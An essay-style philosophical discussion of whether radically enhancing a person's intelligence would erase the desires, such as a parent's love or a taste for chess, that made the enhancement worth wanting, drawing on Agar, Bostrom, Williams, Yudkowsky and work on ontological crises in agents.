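# Whether Radical Cognitive Enhancement Would Remove the Desires That Make It Worth Wanting

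## The question and the distinctions it needs

Radical cognitive enhancement would raise a person's mental capacities, such as memory, reasoning or attention, far beyond anything an unaided human has reached. Nobody can do this yet, and philosophers have treated it mainly as an ethical question, asking whether it would be good for the person enhanced. Part of the debate is about desire. People who want to be much more intelligent usually want it for the sake of things they already care about, and some philosophers and forum writers suspect that a large enough gain in intelligence would make them stop caring about those things.

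Suppose a woman has a young daughter with an illness no doctor can treat. She believes a far more powerful mind than hers could find a cure, and a clinic offers to give her such a mind. Before she agrees, the doctors warn her that her enhanced self will remember her daughter in every detail but may no longer care about her. The woman wanted the intelligence for her daughter's sake, so she no longer knows whether she has any reason to go ahead.

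Put in general terms and in the first person, her difficulty becomes an argument:

1. I want enhancement for the sake of certain final desires, that is, desires for things I want for their own sake.
2. Those desires depend on my present capacities.
3. A radical increase in my intelligence would remove them.
4. A future without them gives me little reason to want it.

So I have little reason to want the increase.

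The conclusion is about prudence, or what a person has reason to want for her own life. Even if it is true, a health ministry might have excellent reasons to want the woman enhanced, and she might even have a duty to accept. The argument also doesn't require enhanced lives to be bad. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) separates the objection that such lives would be worse than human lives from the objection that we could not benefit by moving into them, however good they were. Only the second objection is at issue here. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Nicholas Agar (2014), the argument's chief defender, finds nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, but thinks that his own values would still make it a mistake for him to become posthuman.

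The argument is strong only to the extent that enhancement threatens the desires that made the woman want it. A taste for crossword puzzles depends on finding them hard, so it might not survive a great increase in intelligence. Love for a child may depend on quite different features of a person. If enhancement removed the woman's taste for crosswords but left her love for her daughter, she would have lost something, but hardly enough to support the conclusion.

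### How large an increase

Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving the internal or external systems that process information. They define cognition as the processes an organism uses to organise information: perception, attention, understanding and memory. This definition is broad enough that an external system could be a notebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) records a narrower usage, standard in the ethical literature, which covers only biomedical interventions that go beyond what health requires, so a steroid that restores normal breathing to someone with allergies counts as treatment. The boundary between enhancement and medicine matters to insurers and sports authorities, but much less to the woman at the clinic, whose worry would be the same if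 the clinic used a drug, an implant or a course of study.

The size of the enhancement does matter to her. In his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it improves an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical if the new level greatly exceeds that. He accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects the radical kind. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists his examples of radical change, including running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years and having an intellect a thousand times faster and more creative than any today.

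Bostrom's definition sets a similar threshold. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human being could attain without new technology. He names three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to remain healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the ability to appreciate music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond with appropriate feeling to events and other people. Since one posthuman capacity is enough, the definition includes a being with vastly enhanced cognition and ordinary human emotional capacity, as well as a being with both enhanced. Bostrom adds that cognition and emotion overlap, so it is not obvious that anyone could enhance one without changing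 the other.

Both definitions measure from what humans can do now, which the reviewer of Agar's book saw as a problem. Computers have already extended human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible at the end of the eighteenth century, so a critic of that period could have condemned computers as radical enhancement. Bostrom's wording partly avoids this problem by specifying current humans without new technology, but the threshold still depends on the date.

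Premise 3 is about how much a person's capacities change, whereas both definitions measure enhancement by distance from the human maximum. Someone of average ability who rose to the level of the most gifted mathematician alive would have had a moderate enhancement under either definition, however vast the step might seem to her. People at that level already exist, so we can at least check whether they care about their children and friends, which we can't do for anyone beyond the human range.

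### Losing a desire

Many changes in what people want are harmless, and the distinction between final and instrumental desires explains why. In an example from *Premise one* (Ammann 2023), someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box wants to have the box at hand. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it. Her desire for the box was instrumental, because she wanted it as a means to the chocolates, and she still likes chocolate as much as before. Similarly, the woman at the clinic would stop wanting a cure-finding intellect if another laboratory found the cure tomorrow, and she would have no cause for regret.

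A change in someone's means can look like a change in their ends. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that knowledge itself alters and deletes people's "terminal goals", another name for final desires. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to succeed in the hunt and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about cellular automata. One commenter answered that most of the goals in the post look instrumental. Few mathematicians want to settle such a question just to have settled it. They want the interest of a puzzle, or the status that comes with publishing, and the hunter might want much the same. Behaviour alone will not always show which reading is right. Ammann imagines a man, Garry, who learns to love poetry. He may have acquired a new final desire, or he may have found another source of the pleasure he always wanted.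 Only the loss of final desires counts towards premise 3, so anyone who offers evidence for that premise has to rule out the instrumental reading.

Final desires can also change in more than one way. Value change is any lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake, for better or worse. Ammann divides it into replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one, as when a meat-eater changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without giving any up, as when a man who already prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. In refinement, an existing value becomes more exact, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think that it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Development and refinement do not threaten the daughter. Premise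 3 requires that a desire be lost, either because another displaces it or because it lapses and nothing takes its place. Ammann has no separate category for a plain lapse, though she does not claim that her list is complete, and a lapse is arguably what the woman has most reason to fear.

Some apparent changes in a person's values may not be changes, because she may only be discovering what she valued all along. Ammann's test is whether she could, in the relevant sense, have developed differently. A child who hates all violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to think that a strong state with a monopoly of force is the best protection against violence. Since the early feeling leaves both paths open, whichever view the adult reaches is a genuine change.

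The test needs some care when applied to enhancement. If a large enough increase in intelligence removed parental love from everyone who underwent it, the loss would be inevitable after the procedure, but that would hardly show that indifference was already latent in every parent. The idea of unfolding is more plausible for other desires. A man who wants revenge for an insult, and stops wanting it when he understands that the other person did nothing wrong, may say with some justification that he never wanted revenge on an innocent person.

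Value drift is a change in values that the person did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, describes a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Davies thinks she might have reason to resist the change, or at least to make it harder for her later self to act on its new interests, even though that will frustrate her when she is older. The example involves only normal human psychology. If the woman at the clinic goes ahead, she chooses to become more intelligent but only risks becoming indifferent to her daughter, so losing her love for her daughter would still be drift.

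### Williams on what makes a future worth wanting

Premise 4 takes the argument from a prediction about desires to a claim about reasons. Its best-known philosophical source is Bernard Williams's essay on immortality, "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The essay discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir and has been forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her has already happened. She has become bored and cold, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

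Williams began by asking why death is bad for the person who dies. Many desires do not help answer this, because a person has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. If I am going to be here tomorrow, I want to have dinner and not to have toothache, but these wants give me no reason to be here. But someone who wants to finish a book, or to see her children grow up, has a reason to stay alive so that she can. Williams called such desires categorical.

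The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Williams on immortality* distinguish categorical desires from others by what would satisfy them. Some desires can be satisfied either by achieving their aim or by removing the desire. Hunger is perhaps an example, since a pill that killed the appetite would deal with it as well as a meal would. A categorical desire can be satisfied only by achieving its aim, so a pill that stopped the woman from minding about her daughter's illness would give her nothing she wanted.

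Bostrom makes a related point about interests. A person who no longer needed sleep would have no reason to sleep, and her present need for sleep gives her no reason to keep needing it. He allows that some people may have a different kind of interest, which he too calls categorical, that gives them reason to avoid changes that would end it.

A desire can be final without being categorical. I may want the taste of chocolate for its own sake without wanting to stay alive for it. Premise 1 is about final desires, but premise 4 is convincing mainly when those desires are also categorical, since nobody would turn down a better life merely because her favourite sweet would no longer appeal to her.

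Williams set two conditions that a future life must meet to attract me. The first, which we can call the identity condition, is that I must be the one who lives it. The second, the aims condition, is that the state in which I survive must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all. The woman's case meets only the identity condition. Her enhanced self has her memories and, let us suppose, is the same person by any ordinary standard, but the life on offer has lost its connection with what she now lives for.

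Premise 4 applies a version of the aims condition to a choice of capacities. Williams applied the condition to a choice of lifespans, and used it to build a dilemma about living for ever. If my character stays the same, I will eventually be bored, as Elina was. If it changes enough to prevent boredom, the later life may have too little to do with my present aims. The argument against enhancement needs only the second part of the dilemma, so it does not depend on Williams's much-disputed claim that an endless life with a fixed character must become tedious.

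The aims condition is looser than premise 4 in one respect. It requires a suitable relation to present aims, which a future can have without containing the same desires. A gambler who hopes to be free of gambling achieves that aim when the desire to gamble disappears. So premise 4 is plausible only for desires that the present self wants to keep.

A second complication is what exactly the woman wants. If she wants only her daughter's recovery, then an enhanced self who finds the cure out of scientific interest has given her what she wanted, whatever that self feels about the daughter. A binding contract with the clinic might remove the risk that the enhanced self will never do the work. But most parents also want to be there for their child's life after the recovery and to go on loving the child, and no contract can provide that. Premise 4 rests on this further desire, since a parent who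 cared only about the cure could accept premises 2 and 3 and still sign.

### Which premise each view disputes

Agar defends the whole argument. He holds that many of the things that matter most to us presuppose human-level capacities, and that a future without them is less valuable to us. Davies thinks the case is stronger when it rests on what a particular person values than on values common to the species. He accepts that the worry about radical cognitive enhancement has some force, but he finds Agar's predictions too pessimistic, so his doubts are about premise 3.

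Premise 1 gets less attention than the others, though one could dispute it. Ammann reports the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people reasonably pursue goods they cannot yet fully appreciate, as when someone sets out to learn to enjoy haute cuisine. A person might likewise want a greater mind for the sake of desires she does not yet have.

Bostrom disputes premises 3 and 4. He maintains that a person could keep her memories, her goals and many of her relationships while becoming posthuman, and that for most people the change would not defeat the commitments they care about most.

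Defenders of goal preservation also reject premise 3, but for a different reason. They argue that a rational agent who wants her daughter to be well has a motive to avoid becoming someone who doesn't want that, so she will look for a form of enhancement that preserves the desire. On this view, the woman's hesitation at the clinic is part of the evidence against the prediction.

Some people give authority to idealised desires, which are the desires a person would have with more knowledge, better reasoning and fuller experience. They can grant that the old desires would go, but they dispute premise 4. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what a powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) appealed to what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". If such wishes determine what is good for a person, and the enhanced self's wishes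 are a fair guide to them, then the absence of the woman's present desires from that future does not show that she has little reason to want it.

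## How greater intelligence could remove a desire

In the forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, criticised Yudkowsky's appeal to what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Kruel argued that such people would no longer wish for the same things. They would stop wanting to know what they had already learnt, and they would grow bored with people who had once been like them. Since he holds that knowledge alters final desires, he doubts that an agent that becomes smarter will keep its goals unless they are designed to be stable. If he is right, premises 2 and 3 have a good deal of support.

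Kruel contrasts a hunter-gatherer with a computer scientist, then says that under different circumstances the hunter himself might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The two sets of values barely overlap, and which set the man would want depends on the life he ended up with. Kruel concludes that there is no set of values a person "really" has apart from their circumstances.

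One commenter replied that dependence on circumstances "is not chaos, not absence of a fact". What a woman wants for dinner depends on what she had for lunch, but there is still a fact about what she wants. The reply seems right, but it does not refute the prediction. Someone can have definite values today and still lose them when her circumstances change, which is all that premise 3 requires. A more serious weakness in Kruel's argument is that the hunter and the scientist may be equally intelligent. They differ in education and culture, so the comparison shows that desires depend on upbringing. Kruel needs a further argument to show that they also depend on mental capacity.

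Kruel's example from game theory comes closer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Kruel imagines a player who tends to cooperate until he studies game theory, and then defects for the larger payoff. He asks whether studying game theory helped the player reach his goal or deleted one of his goals. A commenter answered that the player had merely confused himself. If he cared about the other player, the payoffs never described everything he wanted, and no theorem gave him a reason to stop caring. Learning game theory could properly change his mind only by showing him a better way to get what he already wanted.

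That answers what the player had reason to do. It is less reassuring as a prediction about people, because someone who gives up a loyalty through confusion has still lost it. But a more intelligent player should be less prone to confusion, since it is a failure of reasoning.

Kruel also describes a man who wants to feed his tribe, learns some ethics, and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. The man could still care about his tribe. He may have widened an old concern, which Ammann would call development.

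None of these cases settles whether intelligence itself removes final desires, partly because they involve such different processes. To compare these processes in one person, suppose that the woman at the clinic wants not only to look after her daughter but also to beat her brother at chess, to prove or disprove a mathematical conjecture she has worked on for years, to keep her religious faith, and to see justice done.

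### Mistakes and satisfied curiosity

The simplest way to lose a desire is to discover that it rests on a mistake. The woman might want to beat her brother at chess to win his respect, because she thinks he looks down on her. If her enhanced self reads him better and sees that he has always respected her, she will lose that motive.

Her faith is a harder case, because she may want to serve God for God's own sake. That final desire would lose its object if there were no God and her enhanced self realized this. If there is a God, greater intelligence might strengthen the desire instead. Even if she lost her faith, she might not have had reason to guard against the loss, since she wanted to serve a real God. But some believers also want to keep believing, for comfort or because their marriage and friendships grew up around a church, and they do have something to fear from better reasoning.

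Other desires end because they are satisfied. Kruel remarks that if you already knew a film, you wouldn't watch it. People do watch films again, but not to find out what happens. A viewer may well want to know the ending for its own sake, and that desire disappears once they know it. It would be odd to call this a loss. One commenter pointed out that he might recommend a film he had no particular desire to see again. Similarly, a wiser self might lose interest in something and still recommend it to an earlier self. If the woman's enhanced self settles the conjecture in an afternoon, her desire to know the answer will end because it has been satisfied, as she always hoped.

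She might still have hoped to earn the answer, or to go on being curious afterwards. In the discussion under *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one participant raised a similar worry about machines. If a system could answer any question, they argued, research would lose much of its value even for people who never consulted it, because their ignorance would be an artificial barrier that they had chosen to keep. A Nobel Prize would mean less if humanity could have had the result by asking the system. Others replied that research can be enjoyable in itself, and that a system that cared about human problems could decline to answer. The worried participant thought the only real solution was for people to become as intelligent as the system. People would then make the discoveries themselves, so the worry about an all-knowing machine gives the woman no reason to refuse enhancement and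 may give her one to accept it.

### Activities that become too easy

Adults soon tire of noughts and crosses because they can see that a careful player never loses. A sufficiently enhanced mind might tire of chess in the same way, and perhaps of most of the work mathematicians now do.

Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen, and he has tried to work out how far it would go in his essays on fun theory, his term for the study of what would make a very long or very capable life enjoyable. *Complex Novelty* (2008) uses the example of a Rubik's Cube. A novice who solves one learns some general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. She then learns less from a larger cube because she already knows those ideas. Learning therefore uses up enjoyment, and clever people use it up sooner because they learn faster. On this reasoning alone, greater intelligence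 would mean less fun in total.

Yudkowsky answers that the supply of enjoyable problems does not stay fixed. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube. The enjoyable problems for any mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind grows, some problems become too easy and others that were out of reach become merely very difficult. In a related essay, *Singularity Fun Theory*, he says that enhanced people would be easily bored only by human-level challenges. He also suggests that the space of fun grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence, but he infers this from the single step from apes to humans and has no scale for measuring either quantity.

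The argument in *Complex Novelty* requires less. If N is the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows roughly as 2 to the power N. If the number it would enjoy grew only as N², doubling the mind's size would quadruple the number of enjoyable problems. Yudkowsky thinks this would still leave far more than anyone could finish before moving on to the next level. But the calculation doesn't include speed, and a mind that doubled in size and worked eight times as fast would exhaust four times as many problems in half the time.

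Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver problem to argue that new insights need never run out. The problem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short table of rules. It is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. The answer is 1 for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. No general procedure can compute the whole series, so larger machines will keep behaving in ways that nobody could have derived from the smaller ones. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he concedes that someone might not find an eternity of slightly larger Turing machines very exciting.

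Several readers shared that doubt. One suspected that the universe might not contain enough natural problems, ones that nobody invented just to provide a challenge, and could not see how solving yet another random mathematical problem was better than carving yet another table leg. The table legs come from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which Yudkowsky was answering. In it Peer, a man who lives as a computer program, has altered himself to find carving them fascinating and has finished 162,329. His method would cure boredom at any level of intelligence, since one can always change the desire to suit the activity. But his contentment is little help to the woman in deciding whether to become like him. As a commenter on Kruel's post warned when discussing how to improve dogs' lives, "would not complain about after the fact" is different from "would willingly choose".

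Fun theory helps with the conjecture if what she loves is working at the edge of her ability. There would be harder conjectures, and she could care about them as she cares about this one. The theory helps much less with the games she plays with her brother. After enhancement, she might enjoy a harder game against a stronger opponent just as much, but she wouldn't be playing with him.

The love of novelty might be at risk. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, but that we now want novelty for its own sake. An efficient agent without that desire would search for better methods only while searching was worthwhile, then use the best one repeatedly. Human curiosity therefore does not follow from intelligence, and a procedure that improved the woman's reasoning could still leave her without it. Some readers doubted that the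 desire is as widespread as Yudkowsky thinks. One pointed to people who are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and who seem to want a new car mainly as a sign of status.

Yudkowsky also describes a "cute little nightmare" in which a conscious chess program enjoys every game because every position looks new to it, until it sees its own code and finds the same routine running each time. A mind that fully understood its own intelligence might become bored with everything in the same way. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, because he already knows in outline how learning works and it hasn't bored him. He adds that boredom should apply only to a middle range of activities, between basic processes like breathing and very general ones such as valuing sentient minds. On that view, the woman's enhanced self could tire of any number of puzzles without tiring of her daughter. But this is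 an account of how boredom ought to work, and he says our actual emotional circuitry is probably different.

How fast she changes could matter as well. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky proposes that people should become smarter quickly enough to make sense of their old experiences but slowly enough to absorb the new intelligence. He imagines people leaving old challenges behind a few at a time over a long life, whereas the clinic is offering to raise the woman's intelligence all at once.

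### Bonds between people who are no longer equals

The woman could beat her brother tonight if she copied her moves from a chess program. She doesn't want to, because she wants to win a contest in which he has a chance, and enhancement would make such a contest impossible. She could give him a handicap by playing without her queen or with much less time. In *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky similarly suggests inventing a new game to play with the Rubik's Cube once you have solved it. But something would still be missing if she had to weaken herself each time, and her brother would probably notice.

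The same problem arises wherever people enjoy each other's company as equals. Friends like to surprise each other and to win an argument now and then. If the woman could predict every sentence of a conversation before it began, she might still wish her friends well but no longer want to spend an evening with them. People often want that kind of company for its own sake, and harder puzzles would not make up for losing it. Agar raises a related worry about couples.

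The fact that people care little about insects is weak evidence that a vastly more intelligent mind would care little about people, because insects differ from people in much more than intelligence. An enhanced person would have been raised by people and would remember being unenhanced. Newborn babies are a fairer comparison, since they understand far less than any adult and most adults still don't want them to suffer. People's love for their mothers also doesn't depend on how intelligent their mothers are. This kind of affection is tied to a particular person and a shared history, and the enhanced self would still have both.

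The bond with her daughter began in extreme inequality, so it looks safer than the rivalry with her brother, though it is less secure over a longer period. Many parents look forward to the day when a child can disagree with them on equal terms, but the daughter of a radically enhanced mother might never be able to. The mother could always love her daughter and still lose the adult friendship she had hoped for.

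### Desires that lose their place in a new picture of the world

A more intelligent person might come to understand the world in such different terms that an old desire no longer clearly applied to anything. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology, in his sense, is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If an agent's goal refers to things in its old model, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent adopts a new one. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learnt classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

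His proposal is to translate. Suppose that U₀ gives the value of each state t in the old model. The agent finds a rule that says, for each state s in the new model, how likely it is that s corresponds to each of the old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) U₀(t)

To find the rule, de Blanc looks for mappings between the two models in both directions. The mappings should let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what the agent's actions will do and what the agent will observe.

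De Blanc tried this on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can tell when it has reached either end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points. The best result matched the new right-hand end with the old one, and the new middle position with the two old middle positions, at a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. But the two corridors have nearly the same structure, and de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. He notes that people face such crises too, and suggests finding out how they deal with them.

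*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and people, and its goal is defined in terms of them. When a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, the robot crashes because the new model contains no coins. Wei Dai thinks people may be more like this robot than they realise. Our everyday model treats oneself, other people and matter as basic kinds of thing, and it represents pain almost as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. So far we have avoided the robot's problem by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular purposes, so nobody has had to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Wei Dai doubts that this would work in a future where people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

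If he is right, even the woman's love for her daughter might be in danger, because a daughter, like a coin, is not a basic ingredient of physics. His readers made some good replies. One said that learning about atoms had never made it hard for him to eat apples. Another argued that our desires were always about the real world, because the world produces our everyday picture by some definite process, which we can trace back to find what the desires refer to. A third distinguished things that are not fundamental from things that are not real, and thought that discovering something was unreal was a much harder problem. Even if the mother came to think of her daughter as an immensely complicated physical process, the daughter would still be real and would still need looking after.

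God might turn out to be unreal, and so might justice as the woman conceives it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example, in which the believer's goals suddenly seem obsolete and she has to rebuild them around a new view of the world. Wei Dai disagrees because he thinks a model of the world with gods, people and matter differs very little from one with just people and matter, compared with a model made up of particles. He seems right about the first two models, but a small change in a model can remove the thing a person cared about most. One of his readers argued that someone who considers God's displeasure worse than every other evil will hardly ever act on her lesser preferences, so if she stops believing in God, she must suddenly rely on preferences she has mostly ignored.

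As for justice, the woman may believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they were free to act otherwise, in a sense that no physical system could be. Another reader said that when people learn that human beings are physical systems, some deny it, some adjust their idea of free will to fit, and others conclude that there is no free will. If the woman's enhanced self drew the last conclusion, she could no longer want people to get what they deserve. She could still want to protect victims and prevent further wrongs. That might be the same desire better understood or a replacement for it, depending on how much desert had mattered to her.

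It is hard to judge how often these crises would arise. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Wei Dai allows that the deepest crisis may have no resolution. People who dislike moral arbitrariness would be satisfied only by a principled translation of our values, and our everyday model may be too much of a jumble to permit one. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to value drift, because such research can overturn the terms in which the AI understands its goals. If the same holds for people, the woman can't have a mind powerful enough to find the cure and also be sure that her values will stay the same.

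But a larger mind can acquire new concepts without giving up its old ones. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram describes brains as extracting simplifying features from a world too complicated to follow in detail, and suggests that a bigger brain might hold more of those features at once. "Daughter" is presumably one such feature, and a very useful one. An enhanced mother could understand the physics of her daughter's body as well as any physicist and still think of her as her daughter.

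### Changes to the brain that go beyond intelligence

In all the cases so far, the enhanced self loses a desire because of something she learns or becomes able to do. She could also lose one because the procedure altered the parts of her brain that produce it. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the others as they are now, so a change that improves reasoning could disturb the balance between reasoning and feeling.

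Williams syndrome, a condition in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, suggests that thought and social feeling can be closely linked. People who have it usually find spatial tasks very difficult but speak fluently, and as children they approach strangers without the ordinary fear. One explanation is that the frontal regions that handle social life are of normal size while the back of the brain is smaller than usual, so social signals have more influence. Most people with the condition have learning difficulties, so it is not a model of enhancement. But it does suggest that changing the relative strength of brain systems can change how a person feels about others, in this case by making them warmer.

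If the woman's concern for others depends on empathy, and her empathy depends partly on recognising minds like her own, she might keep the capacity for empathy but no longer feel it for ordinary people. In Ted Chiang's story "Understand", an experimental treatment makes two men enormously more intelligent, and one loses interest in ordinary people while the other sets out to save them. The story illustrates how the same gain in intelligence could go with either attitude, though it is not evidence of what would happen.

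The brain may be less fragile than this suggests. Biological systems tolerate a good deal of disturbance, and people often recover abilities after an injury as other brain regions take over. Some enhancements might also be fairly self-contained. A larger short-term memory seems less likely to alter a mother's affections than a redesign of her frontal cortex. One test for hidden harms is to ask why the change did not already evolve, if it would have been easy and had no drawbacks. Sometimes the reason is harmless. A bigger brain needs more food, which is now cheap, and a bigger head makes birth more dangerous, which surgery can now help with. But evolution selected for surviving children regardless of anyone's happiness or ideals, so a change that failed to evolve for harmless reasons could still damage something the woman cares about.

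This is the most serious danger to her love for her daughter, and it could also remove her concern for justice. It could happen without a false belief or a loss of equality, and finding harder problems to work on would not prevent it. She might not notice, because if her attachment weakened a little at a time while her other emotions adjusted, each stage might feel normal and she would have less and less reason to complain. But the loss would come from the method and not from the intelligence, so a clinic that understood the brain well enough might avoid it. Before she agrees, she needs to know what the procedure does to the systems that attach her to her child, which she can't learn from evidence that it makes people better at mathematics.

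## The case for refusing: values tied to human capacities

The prediction that enhancement will remove a desire is not by itself a reason to refuse. The woman's enhanced self might be content without chess, or even without her daughter, and might find other things far more rewarding. Anyone who thinks she should refuse has to explain why that future contentment should not reassure her now.

Nicholas Agar offers the fullest explanation, although he first supported enhancement. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), he defended technologies that would let parents enhance their future children. Bronstein (2010) notes in *Book review* that Agar then denied that enhancement might destroy life's meaning, and seemed to expect enhanced people to find meaning in newer and harder projects. Yudkowsky says much the same about fun. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued that we should reject radical enhancement,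 and he developed the case in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013). He can still accept that enhanced people would have harder projects, because those projects could be excellent and yet be worth little to the person deciding whether to be enhanced.

### Values that hold for human beings

Agar calls his position species-relativism. He holds that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another, without either species being mistaken. In his letter to Danaher, Agar says that neither chimpanzees nor posthumans are objectively inferior, but that it would be a mistake for him to become either. The values he has in mind presuppose human capacities. He writes that we care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, and that we care about the distinctively human ways we relate to the people closest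 to us. A mind that could understand every motive of an Austen character at a glance might find little value in the novels.

Agar illustrates the view with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The resulting "pod people" keep all their human memories. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they can no longer feel love, ambition or faith, but they cooperate far better than people do and are glad to be free of rejection and failure. They spend their time trying to convert everyone else. Davies separates two of Agar's claims. The first is that being a pod person is not objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lot. The second is that it would still be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew that she would have reason to be glad of it afterwards.

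Agar calls this kind of change "transformative" (quoted in Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*), meaning that it warrants a significant change in how someone evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. *Truly Human Enhancement* adds that some transformative changes are rationally irreversible. A pod person from *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* has no reason to want to change back, so her satisfaction gives a human being no reason to join her.

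The example shows that a change can be a mistake even though the changed person welcomes it. But it is convincing partly because pod people lose almost everything. An enhanced person might love and grieve as much as ever, so the example does not establish that radical cognitive enhancement would be such a mistake.

John Danaher, the recipient of Agar's letter, set out the argument in steps in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The first premise is that human beings should pursue policies that promote or honour their values and avoid policies that do not. Danaher supplied this premise because Agar had left it unstated. The argument continues that some of what one species values may lack value for another. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species, and their experiences and ways of living may therefore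 lack value for us, so we should not pursue it. Danaher also asked why, if a posthuman life lacks value only from the human point of view, we should not move to a point of view from which it has value. Agar's answer is that boundaries between species are more likely to be morally significant than boundaries between cultures.

That answer relies heavily on species membership. Agar uses the standard biological definition of a species, a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he thinks radical enhancement has a good chance of creating barriers to breeding. Blackford doubts this, because the barriers would be mostly psychological and might be no greater than those that already separate people of different cultures and classes. Even if such barriers did arise, they would not explain what an enhanced person had lost, since the woman might stop loving her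 daughter while still being able to have children with any man in her town.

Blackford also doubts that human beings share enough values to complete Agar's list. People everywhere care about their kin and the security of their societies, but they disagree beyond an ill-defined minimum. If there were a richer set of shared values, it might include a dislike of human limits, which would favour enhancement. He thinks Agar would have a stronger argument if he appealed to whatever values he happens to share with his readers.

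Davies goes further and restates the argument in terms of individuals. He thinks a person's reason to resist a change depends on how much the threatened value matters to her, regardless of how common that value is among humans. If a man is emotionally closed off, suffers from the few emotions he has and longs to be rid of them, it might not be so bad for him if the pod people took him. The argument still applies to the woman, since her worry was always about her own love for her own child. Agar comes close to this version when he appeals in his letter to his own "particular values".

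### Goods found only inside an activity

Agar argues that greater intelligence would threaten what people value, drawing on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between the internal and external goods of a practice. The external goods of chess include prize money and fame, which a person could get in other ways. Its internal goods come from playing the game, such as the satisfaction of working out a deep combination. A radically enhanced player could win prizes more efficiently but lose some of the internal goods that human players now find in chess.

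Agar therefore judges enhancements by two standards. The first, which he calls the objective ideal, is how much an enhancement improves an ability that is useful to us. The second, the anthropocentric ideal, also takes into account what the ability is worth in itself to a human being, which depends on the internal goods it makes possible. A brain implant could score very well on the first and badly on the second.

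Agar's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that the machine held 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that power on a chip in her head could match Deep Blue. But Agar thinks she would lack Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years. If every player had the chip, the game would lose its point.

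The reviewer was not persuaded. He thought there would still be room for ingenuity unless the chip contained every possible game. Like Yudkowsky, he expected smarter people to find harder problems, which might console a player who loves difficulty but not one who loves chess itself. He asked whether Descartes' mathematical genius would have had less intrinsic value if Descartes had owned a modern computer. That seems unlikely. But Descartes would still have had to think of analytic geometry, whereas the chip does the thinking that makes chess worth playing. Descartes with a computer is more like a player who uses one to prepare for matches, as professionals now do.

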